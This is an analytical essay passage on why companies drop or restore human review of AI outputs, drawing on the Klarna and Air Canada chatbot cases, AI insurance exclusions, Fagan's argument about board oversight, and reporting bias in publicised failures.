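Competitive pressure can also lead companies to bring people back. In 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human agent.

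Klarna had removed the human check to cut costs, then restored part of it out of concern for customers. It kept the assistant, and later in 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 agents. The people Klarna hired don't approve the assistant's answers in advance. They help customers who ask for a person, so they may never see a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

Courts can make errors more expensive. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

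The principle matters more than the sum, because if the airline had won, companies could have avoided liability by using software to answer customers. But a C$650 payment gives companies little reason to have people check those answers. If each check cost C$2, checking would pay for itself only if more than one answer in 325 led to such a payment, and few customers take an airline to a tribunal over a fare. An airline would do better to correct the chatbot or limit the topics it covers.

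Business insurance can weaken or strengthen this pressure. A policy that covers all AI mistakes at a fixed premium gives a firm less reason to prevent them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm with such an exclusion has to pay for its AI's mistakes itself, which makes checks more valuable to it, unless it has so little money that a large claim would bankrupt it anyway.

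Other insurers had begun to sell cover for AI mistakes. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from faulty AI tools. An insurer that takes on this risk has a reason to examine how a customer checks its AI before setting the price. A careful firm could then benefit every year by paying lower premiums, not only after a disaster. Insurers could just as well offer lower premiums for automated tests if they find that these prevent more losses than human checks do.

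### Will boards still need to watch?

A company's directors oversee the managers who decide what to check. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that this oversight will also erode, even if no company behaves recklessly.

He imagines a firm whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the law changes. At first, the directors may need to have tax specialists verify the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, the directors can meet their legal duties by making sure it stays better, which might take little more than confirming that someone has installed the latest version. Nobody expects an accountant to redo a calculator's sums by hand. As machines become better at more tasks, including monitoring, directors have less left to do.

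Fagan makes this conditional on machines becoming that capable, and he thinks no corporation today has eliminated managers' discretion. American law still requires directors to be natural persons, which keeps people on the board but doesn't guarantee them a meaningful role. European data protection law tries to address this problem for decisions about individuals. Regulators don't accept a token review by someone who lacks the authority or knowledge to overrule the machine.

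The comparison with a calculator is the weak point, because anyone can confirm that 7 × 8 is 56, but directors who can't judge tax advice also can't easily tell whether the software still gives better advice than people. They would need tests designed by someone other than the software's seller. If those tests were good, giving up the other checks might be sensible, and blaming competition for it would be misleading.

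### The cases nobody hears about

Publicised cases are not a random sample. Knight is famous because it lost $460 million, and Klarna because it reversed its decision. A company has little reason to announce that it dropped a review and saved money without trouble, or that it kept its reviewers.

Suppose that 1,000 firms drop a human check, ten suffer a disaster, and the other 990 save money. If newspapers report every disaster and one in 100 of the successes, readers will see about ten of each. They will conclude that dropping the check fails half the time, when it fails 1% of the time. Companies that sell AI create the opposite bias when they publish only accounts from satisfied customers.

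Anthropic appears here so often partly because it publishes more about its own work than most companies do. Its engineers are learning to trust a tool that they build and can repair when it fails, whereas a bank or hospital that buys the same tool can't repair it.

Better evidence would come from people who examine firms whether or not something has gone wrong. Brokerage examiners already do this, and insurers see the records of many client firms. If they published how many firms had reduced their human checks, how error rates changed, and which firms then gained or lost customers, researchers could start to tell whether firms reduced checks because of competition or because of cost, trust or neglect.
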